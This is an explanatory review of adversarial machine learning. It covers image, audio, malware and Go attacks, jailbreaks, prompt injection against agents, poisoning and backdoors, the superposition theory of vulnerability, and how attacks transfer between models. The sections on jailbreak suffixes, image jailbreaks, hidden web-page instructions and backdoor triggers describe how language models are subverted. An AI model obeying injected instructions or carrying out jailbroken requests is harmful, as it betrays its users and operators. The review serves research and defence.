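# Shared adversarial weaknesses across AI domains and the search for a common defence

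## Adversarial attacks in different domains and what a shared defence would be

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make machine learning systems fail, and of defences against those attacks. A model learns statistical patterns from data, and an attacker who controls some of that data, or the inputs the model receives later, can exploit those patterns. Researchers have found such attacks in most domains (kinds of input or application) they have examined, including image recognition, language models, speech recognition, game-playing programs and malware detectors, which sort harmful software from harmless. They have mostly built defences for one domain at a time. Whether one defence could work in several domains depends a good deal on whether the failures share a cause or only look alike.

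The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for the field, which separates attacks on a model in use from attacks on its training (NIST, 2025). It also covers the theft of private training data, a different problem that is not discussed below.

### Attacks on a finished model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, without changing the correct answer. The classic case is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would alter its answer. The new pictures looked the same to a person, but the network labelled a whole set of them "ostrich", whatever they showed. Current models that read images and text together have the same weakness. In NVIDIA's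 *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a lightly altered picture of a red traffic light led such a model to answer "go". The attacker had complete access to the model, and NVIDIA found that a printed sticker version would probably fail on a real street.

Speech recognition fails in a similar way. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, transcribed them as any phrase they chose, though each altered recording was over 99.9% similar to the original. They tried ten target phrases on each of 100 clips and succeeded every time. But in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) noted that people could easily hear the changes in the targeted attacks of that period, and that the attacks stopped working when the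 recordings were played aloud. Their own version hid the changes beneath louder sounds, where listeners effectively could not hear them. They also made progress on attacks that work when played aloud, but only in simulated rooms.

In malware detection, the attacker wants a harmful program to pass as harmless. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) automatically produced thousands of altered Android apps that evaded a leading classifier called DREBIN and a hardened version of it. Each app took a few minutes to produce.

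Attacks in game play look different because the attacker is an opponent and has no existing input to alter. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Using only legal moves, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo by steering it into positions where it blunders.

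Attacks on language models include jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In one case NIST cites, a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the word appeared as a picture made of keyboard characters. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to override the instructions of its user or operator. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Prompt injection is more dangerous for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, because a hostile page can change what the system does as well as what it writes.

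### Attacks on training

Poisoning means corrupting a model, or the data it learns from, before anyone uses it. Often the aim is a backdoor (or trojan), a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The first backdoor attack, BadNets in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the classifier assigned any picture with the patch to the class the attacker had chosen. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that works as an all-purpose jailbreak. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech backdoor triggered by ordinary background noise. It also describes a backdoored text classifier whose accuracy on clean inputs hardly dropped, so the usual accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor.

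Poisoning is harder than attacking a finished model because the attacker has to reach the training process, but it has happened. NIST records a case in which somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused the service to misclassify that family.

### From spam filters to agents

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when two research groups showed that a few well-chosen changes would get a spam email past a simple filter and leave the message readable. Spammers were discovering much the same by trial and error. They misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones, and in 2005 they began putting the message inside an image. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added visual noise that defeated it. The first poisoning attack followed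 in 2006, against a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. In 2013 Szegedy's group and another led by Biggio independently found that they could attack neural networks efficiently by calculating how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, then changing every part in the harmful direction. Szegedy's paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" and drew most of the attention to images. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that many later researchers thought the field began there and rediscovered things already known about spam.

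For years, researchers tested attacks mainly on images, though some extended them to speech, video and games. Interest then moved to language models. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and its 2025 taxonomy already includes agent hijacking. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that this shift has brought progress. They think the old problem of tiny changes to images is still largely unsolved, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and measure. Research on models that take several kinds of input also concentrates on images and video. Of the 65 such studies tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio.

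### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every researcher who proposes a defence to state a threat model specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works. Attackers' goals vary a lot by domain. A malware author gains nothing if a harmless program is classified as harmful. An attacker on a speech system gains little from one misspelled word, which is why Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the transcript matched their target phrase exactly.

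An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from white-box access, which covers the full design and all the parameters, to black-box access, which at most allows sending inputs and looking at the outputs. The attack on KataGo fell in between because Wang's group could run the network on any position but did not use its internal weights. An attacker with little access can also build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one, which researchers call transfer. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker has full knowledge, because a method that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out.

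For images, researchers usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any of the numbers that make up the picture. A digital picture stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A common budget is 4/255, written as a fraction because researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 4, so 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. A change of 4 is about 1.6% of the full range, and few people would notice it. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the rule is |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the picture. The attacker can change every number by the full ε at once, and a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of them.

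This budget simplifies testing in two ways. Nobody has to check whether the correct answer has changed, since a picture of a cat with invisible noise added still shows a cat, and two defences tested at 4/255 have faced the same limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not respect such limits, but argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. Passing the test is therefore necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

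A sound recording is also a long list of numbers that can each be changed slightly, and Carlini and Wagner measured their changes in decibels. On average, the signal they added was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking.

An attack on an image can limit the change in each pixel to 4/255 of its range, but text has no equivalent small step between one word and another. Changing one letter can reverse a sentence ("now" to "not"), while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning intact, so the number of altered letters doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Rando and colleagues describe a further difficulty with jailbreaks. An adversarial image has to stay close to an original, because if the attack turned a cat into a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. A model should never produce the output a jailbreak seeks, whatever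 the input, so a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any original and every possible input counts as a legitimate attack.

Program files are strict in another way, because changing a few bytes at random may stop the program from running. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) limits the attacker to a fixed set of edits and requires that Sem(x) = Sem(x′), meaning that the altered file must still run and do its original harm. Pierazzi and colleagues add that a detector usually works from features extracted from the file, and that no formula turns a desired list of features back into a working program. An edit that adds one useful feature tends to add others the attacker did not want. Go moves are also all-or-nothing, since a player either places a stone on a point or does not, and the attacker is limited by the rules of the game instead of a budget.

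Pierazzi's group proposed replacing the single limit on perturbation size with four questions that apply in any domain: which edits the attacker can make, what has to keep its meaning, whether the result would look plausible to a person, and whether it would survive routine processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. With these questions, researchers can describe attacks on photographs and on apps in the same terms, which is useful, but they still cannot compare the attacks' strength. A defence that holds at 4/255 on photographs has no defined strength in text until somebody writes a threat model for text.

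An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and Carlini and colleagues regard tests without one as nearly worthless. Some defences only disrupt the sensitivity calculation that standard attacks rely on. The harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who understands how the defence works finds them another way. NIST cites a single study that broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks. Random testing is no substitute for such attacks, since a system that fails once in a billion inputs will pass a million random trials more than 99.9% of the time.

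The attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause the intended failure. With images, researchers can simply count the failures, but with jailbreaks they often use another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues note that some of these judges count any answer short of a refusal as a success. A 20% success rate may therefore mean quite different things in different domains.

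### Three meanings of a shared defence

The most ambitious shared defence would be one algorithm that works unchanged in every domain. The problem with budgets makes this look unlikely for anything that operates on raw inputs, since a routine that adds faint noise to a photograph would break a program file. A shared algorithm is more plausible inside the model. A neural network turns every input, whether words or pixels, into a list of numbers (its representation), and those numbers can shift by small amounts. A defence that works on representations could in principle ignore which domain the input came from.

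A shared defence could also mean, more modestly, one method that engineers adapt to each domain. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate. It generates attacks against a model during training so that the model learns to respond to them correctly. The attacker tries to maximise the model's error while the trainer tries to minimise it. The idea applies in any domain, but each domain needs its own way of generating attacks. NIST lists adversarial training among three approaches to adversarial examples that have held up, along with randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. All three reduce accuracy, increase computing time, or do both.

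In its weakest sense, a shared defence is a single process for adding protective layers and tests around models that may have little in common. Biggio and Roli describe a process in which developers list the likely threats, simulate the attacks, add countermeasures, and repeat these steps before release instead of waiting for real attackers. NVIDIA similarly recommends checking inputs and outputs and putting separate safety controls around a model that reads untrusted images. A shared process could be well worth having even if the failures in different domains were unrelated. We could therefore infer almost nothing about causes from its success, but a great deal from the success of one unchanged algorithm in every domain.

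### Four tests for a common cause

Researchers have proposed single causes of adversarial weakness before. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed it to linearity. If a network responds to its input much as a weighted sum would, thousands of tiny changes to the input, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. Four kinds of evidence can support or undermine such a claim.

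The most direct test of a supposed cause is intervention, in which researchers change the cause, hold everything else as steady as possible, and see whether the vulnerability changes too. Experiments on superposition, the storing of more features than a representation has dimensions, work this way. An incorrect explanation is least likely to pass this kind of test by chance, but the test usually requires models small enough for researchers to build for the experiment, and the result may not hold in large ones.

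Transfer is easier to observe than to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples against one small network that read handwritten digits and gave them to a slightly smaller one, which misread 20.3% of them. In the opposite direction, the figure was 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The two networks therefore shared some weakness, though most of the attacks did not transfer. That weakness may simply have come from learning from the same kind of data. Transfer between domains would be stronger evidence of a common weakness, but it usually can't be tested because models in different domains take different inputs. A speech recogniser, for example, cannot take Go moves. Models that accept several kinds of input are the main exception.

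If a defence transfers from one domain to another, that is also weak evidence of a common cause, because one filter can stop two unrelated attacks. A failure to transfer is ambiguous too, because the engineers may have adapted the defence badly.

Finally, a theory of the cause should predict which models and inputs will fail. The linearity explanation did this fairly well for images. It implied that a single calculated step would often be enough to produce an adversarial example, and Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a fast attack. But it offers no obvious reason why KataGo should misjudge large circular groups of stones, which is where it lost most of those games. Jain, Arık and Thakur trace jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and altered inputs to shared weaknesses in how models combine and represent different kinds of input. They may be right, but they were classifying attacks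 that other people had already found, which is much easier than predicting new ones.

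## Do models fail for the same reason? The superposition experiments

Before anyone tested superposition, researchers had at least three explanations of adversarial examples. They developed these mainly by studying images, and each leads to different expectations about other domains.

### Three older explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity explanation comes down to arithmetic. Take a small colour picture made of 150,528 numbers, and suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one. All the changes then push the total the same way, and together they move it by

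150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only √150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.06. Calculating the signs instead makes changes of the same size about 388 times as effective, which is why random noise rarely fools a network that a calculated change fools easily.

A deep network often responds almost linearly to small changes in its input, even though it isn't linear as a whole. This linear explanation of adversarial examples should therefore hold for speech too, since five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second gives an attacker 80,000 numbers to change slightly. It fits text and program files less well, because the attacker can't make thousands of tiny changes to them. For example, a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word is linear, but a spammer beats it with a few words with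 large weights.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the cause lies in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, and training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. People don't notice these patterns, and an attacker can easily change them. To test the idea, the group altered a picture of a dog, for example, until a classifier identified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They trained a new classifier on a whole set of pictures altered this way, whose labels looked wrong to a person. The new classifier could still recognise ordinary, unaltered cats. Only the adversarial changes had linked the training pictures to their labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

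On this view, models that learn from the same data should share weaknesses whatever their design, and any domain with informative but easily altered cues should have the problem. One example is a malware detector that has learned which components harmless apps tend to contain. But the explanation is hard to refute unless somebody names the fragile features in advance, because we can describe almost any successful attack afterwards as an attack on a fragile feature.

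*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) explores a geometric explanation. Classifiers make some mistakes, and in a space with very many dimensions, even a small region of mistakes lies close to nearly every input. A standard result about random noise shows how large this effect can be. If inputs were lists of 150,528 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier got 1% of them wrong, at least half of all inputs would lie within a distance of 2.33 from a mistake, while a typical input would be about 388 from the centre. Photographs are far more structured than noise, so these figures don't carry over. The argument also requires inputs that can be changed in small steps, which makes it plausible for sound but of little use for Go. And it doesn't predict which small change will cause a mistake.

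### How small interferences add up

Many researchers treat a network's internal representation of an input as a sum of features, which are properties of the input such as "mentions a dog". Each feature has its own direction in the representation space, and a stronger feature moves the representation further along that direction. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more than 100 features in it by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input.

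The price is interference. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures how far two directions overlap, and is zero when they are at right angles. Suppose 100 features each have their own dimension, and the network represents a 101st in the same 100 dimensions, with a direction that overlaps by 0.1 with each of the others. If an ordinary input contains three of the hundred features at strength 1, the reading for the 101st is 0.3, although that feature is absent. The network can correct for this by subtracting 0.3 from the reading and setting any negative result to zero. But if an attacker raises all hundred features by 0.08, the interference grows by 100 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the corrected reading for the absent feature is 0.8. Random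 changes of the same size would typically shift the reading by about 0.08.

This is the same sum as in the linear case, except that it runs over features instead of pixels. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents superposition as a refinement of linearity. Linearity lets the small changes add up, and the overlaps between features determine which changes matter. The paper also argues that whether a feature is fragile depends on how the network has stored it.

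In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the small networks that most later experiments use. Each network is trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When the attacker could change an input by 10% of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. More training data need not help, because superposition is the best solution to the task the network is given. They were reluctant to guess how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition, and noted that there were good explanations that did not involve it.

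### Changing superposition in small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, were bolder. They argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the primary one. Their networks receive 100 features, compress them into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is the table of weights, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They couldn't set the amount of superposition directly, so they changed the sparsity of the data. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in anything from 100% down to 10% of inputs. When features are rarer, the network packs in more of them. The main attack added a little noise and then took one step in the most harmful direction, again with a budget of 10% of the average input's length.

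Vulnerability rose with superposition. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with the attack that Elhage's group had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped once, where the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs. Two opposite features interfere only negatively, and the ReLU removes that interference by setting negative values to zero.

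The formula Gorton and Lewis print for features per dimension can't be quite right. It is ‖W‖²/n, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and n is 100, the number of features. Each stored feature adds about 1 to ‖W‖², so a network that stores all 100 features scores about 1. Gorton and Lewis treat a value above 1 as the sign of superposition, but even the most crowded network would hardly reach it. Elhage and colleagues divide by the number of hidden dimensions instead. With 20 hidden units, a network that gives each of 20 features its own dimension then scores 1, and one that stores all 100 scores 5, as it should. The mistake is probably one of notation, since Gorton and Lewis use n for the number of dimensions earlier in the paper. It doesn't affect their correlation, because the two versions differ by the same factor of five for every network.

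A more serious worry is that changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis reply that sparser data should, if anything, make a network look more robust, so they have probably underestimated the effect. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, using adversarial training to train new networks for 150,000 steps on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks became less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was twice that in the robust one.

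This fits the theory, although adversarial training could also reduce superposition and vulnerability without one causing the other. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others. If so, the number of features per dimension isn't enough to predict how robust a network is.

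In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects the theory to fragile features. He designated 30 features as strong and 70 as weak in advance, with the strong ones 30 times as large. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at two of those levels. Adversarial training may therefore reduce superposition simply because the network drops features it can't protect.

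The set-up comes close to guaranteeing this result. The attacker's budget is 10% of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At a sparsity of 0.9, the budget is roughly 0.9, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can make a change several times larger than any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because the effect was consistent there. He describes the set-up as an approximation and says the next step is to test real models.

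### Evidence from a real image network

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of candidate features, using only a few at a time. If the layer contains many overlapping features, the rebuilt activity should have more error.

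Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs against attacks of different sizes. When the autoencoders could use the same number of features, they rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis conclude that the robust networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of anything else that would lower the error. But the error might also be lower because a robust network's activity is simpler and varies in fewer ways, which would make it easier for almost any compression method to rebuild.

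In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise object that nobody has tested what else might affect this measure. The layer widths Gorton and Lewis give, from 256 to 2,048 numbers, also fit the larger ResNet-50 better than ResNet18.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features an attack switches on. In the last layer, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the theory, but a weaker single-step attack raised it only to 128. They give no comparison with random noise, so some of the increase may come from the pictures being unusual.

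Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found results that fit the theory less well. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a network spreads its activity over the dictionary. A network that uses ten features equally scores ten, and one that relies mostly on two scores closer to two. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this score everywhere. It often did on ten-class tasks, by up to 60%, but on two-class tasks the score rose, up to double, while the networks became more robust. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, the score fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. Bereska's group concludes that networks add features for defence when they have spare capacity and drop them when they are short of it.

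The two papers don't flatly contradict each other, because neither measures interference in a real network. A network could hold more features and still have less harmful overlap between them. But the simple prediction that robust networks store fewer features doesn't hold in general.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps predict which change an attacker will find. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network must name the class with the most evidence in total. It must first compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers can recalculate the correct answer after every attack, so they count an attack only if that answer has not changed.

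If E is the table of weights that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads classes j and k, then the most efficient change for turning an answer of j into k is

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The attacker should therefore also alter the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how far their directions overlap with w_k − w_j. A standard attack that did not use this formula produced nearly the same changes. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and random directions gave 0.

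The formula and the attack would agree with or without superposition, because in a linear network the formula gives the direction of steepest increase and the attack follows that direction by design. Shi and colleagues note that the formula alone doesn't show superposition to be the source of the weakness.

The controls are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Crowding seems to matter more than the number of classes, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy under attack. When the group forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

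The same reasoning may explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, apart from a rotation of the whole space, the same attacks work best on both. When features often occur together, a network tends to learn particular arrangements, so networks trained on strongly patterned data should end up alike. In the artificial task, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were unrelated, 33% when they came in linked pairs, and 98% when a single pattern linked them all.

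Stevinson's group then studied vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and added a narrow layer just before the final answer. The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, are the most informative evidence on the theory so far.

| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap between classes | Match between overlaps and attack | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
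|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation in the third column excludes the attack's starting and target classes. With two dimensions, the overlaps predicted very well how an attack would affect the other classes. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse". A similar pattern appeared without the narrow layer when the researchers used stronger weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small. In this case, it also made the network use fewer dimensions.

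Going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack, shown in the last column, rose by only about two percentage points. Accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur improved along with accuracy on clean images, so Stevinson's group concludes that adversarial weakness is not just a lack of capacity, which seems right. But removing the overlap in the artificial task also removed the attacks, whereas reducing it here hardly helped. Either the attacks exploit interference in earlier layers, which nobody measured, or they exploit something else. Stevinson's group claims only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, and leaves open whether it is necessary.

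### Is superposition the common cause?

Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial weakness in every domain. A spam filter with a separate weight for each word has no hidden representation in which words could share space, yet spammers got past such filters. Superposition might still be the main cause in large neural networks, whatever their input. Testing this would require changing the amount of superposition in a real network, keeping everything else fixed, and attacking it. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. The narrow layer in the vision transformers comes closest, but it changes only the end of the network. Bereska and colleagues suggest designing networks that limit superposition throughout and then measuring their robustness.

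Language models very probably use superposition. Llama 3 8B, for instance, uses a representation with 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 word pieces. There is much less evidence that jailbreaks exploit the resulting interference. *From Stories to Features* looked at jailbreaks made by a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) reports that these strings, which look like gibberish, push the model's safety-related features towards their opposites, such as "harmful-content generation", before it generates any text. An attack through interference might look like this, but so might any successful jailbreak, since a model presumably represents a request differently when it is about to comply than when it is about to refuse.

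*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes a little closer to an intervention. It tests the same kind of search against a language model that includes sparse autoencoders. On LLaMA-8B, the search stalled and ended 31% further from its goal, as measured by its loss. But the autoencoder may only make the search harder to steer, without removing the weakness, and an adaptive attacker might still succeed. Nobody appears to have varied superposition in a language model and measured the effect on jailbreaks. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

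Some failures don't seem to require interference. When an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, it may have represented the instruction correctly. Its mistake is about whose instructions to follow, and giving every feature its own dimension wouldn't correct that. Ambiguous rules cause a similar difficulty. A model trained both to help with fiction and to refuse dangerous requests can recognise that a character in a story is explaining something dangerous and still decide badly how to respond. A backdoor differs from both cases because the attacker has trained the model to respond to the trigger as it does.

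## When attacks carry over between models and between kinds of input

Researchers can rarely see what causes a failure inside a large network, so they often study whether attacks transfer between models. If an attack built on one model also fools another, the two models probably share a weakness.

Attacks on image classifiers often transfer to other classifiers, but unevenly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs to fool a classifier called ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and then tested the altered photographs on other classifiers. A basic multi-step attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50, 36.5% on VGG-16 (an older network of a related type) and 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. An attack designed to transfer better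 reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer.

Text jailbreaks transfer too. In 2023, researchers used openly available language models to find strings of characters that unlock harmful answers, and the same strings worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 models that read pictures and text together, and found that image jailbreaks hardly transferred between them. Images had looked like an even better route than text because an attacker can adjust pixels in tiny steps.

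### Image jailbreaks that worked on only one model

The models in this experiment have three parts. A vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts those lists into the form the language model receives words in, and the language model writes the answer. The attacker adjusts the picture until the model answers harmful requests it would normally refuse.

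A picture optimized to jailbreak one vision-language model always worked on that model, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. The same picture had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. The resulting picture jailbroke all eight, but no model outside the group.

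Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether an attack would transfer between closely related models. They made a picture to attack one model and tried it on three others that had started from identical parts and been trained on the same data plus some extra. Another language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The picture raised this score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the three related models, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. The effect gradually faded as a single model was trained further on the same data. The attack did not transfer to a model that differed only in having an additional training stage for its projector.

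A picture built using eight models closely related to the target worked almost perfectly on most targets, but not on the one with the additional stage. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model. Schaeffer's group claimed only that a serious effort had mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, not that none exist.

### Two networks with the same answers and different insides

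*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that whether an attack transfers depends on where it takes place. An attack in data space changes the input itself, such as the words of a request, while an attack in representation space changes the numbers that encode the input inside the model. Models that learn from similar data tend to give similar answers to the same input, so data-space attacks can transfer. But each model encodes its inputs differently, so a representation-space attack tuned to one model usually fails on another.

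Their proof compares two simple networks, here called A and B. Network A turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of H numbers, then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

A(x) = w · φ(x).

Network B holds the same information in rotated form. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation and Q⁻¹ reverses it, and its weights are Qᵀw, which makes up for the rotation. Its output is

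B(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks therefore give the same answer to every input, and any change to x does exactly the same harm to both.

If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the representation, A's output moves by w · δ and B's by w · (Qδ), which is generally a different amount. Suppose the representation has two numbers. A reads only the first, while B, rotated by a quarter turn, reads only the second. Adding 1 to the first number moves A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

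For a change of fixed length, the most harmful δ for A points in the same direction as w. The fraction of the harm that carries over to B is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, the average size of this fraction is about √(2/(πH)). Many language models use representations of 4,096 numbers, which gives

√(2/(3.1416 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.01247,

or about 1.2% of the original harm. Half the time, even that small effect pushes B away from what the attacker wants.

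The chance of a large transfer falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that even a tenth of the harm carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion. The typical harm falls much more slowly, and halving it takes four times as many dimensions. Gupta's group describes the harm itself as falling exponentially, but that is true only of the chance of a large transfer.

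### The same contrast in trained models

Gupta and colleagues treat this proof as the first of four settings. They call it kernel regression, after a method that also applies weights to a transformed input. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, so the other three settings use trained models.

In one experiment, researchers trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training, and each reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 pictures from one class and looked for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They built each attack on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on the rest. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other networks. When they changed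 the numbers at an inner layer, the attack worked on the networks it was built on but had much less effect on the others. Making the change larger or building it on more networks did not help it transfer. Attacks at the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

These are favourable conditions for pixel attacks, because the ten networks shared a design and a training set. The budgets, from 0.25 to 1, were also much larger than 4/255, which is about 0.016. The low transfer rates between different designs in Wang and Ge's benchmark are a better guide to what an attacker can expect from a simple attack.

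For language models, the group used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors, 80 in this experiment, that an experimenter inserts in front of a request after the model has turned the words into numbers, so it need not correspond to any text a person could type. The experiment divided eight models into three sets, because a soft prompt fits only models with representations of the same length. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another in its set. They also worked erratically on the models they were made for, which limits what the test can show. For the comparison with ordinary text, the group relied on the 2023 results, which came from different models.

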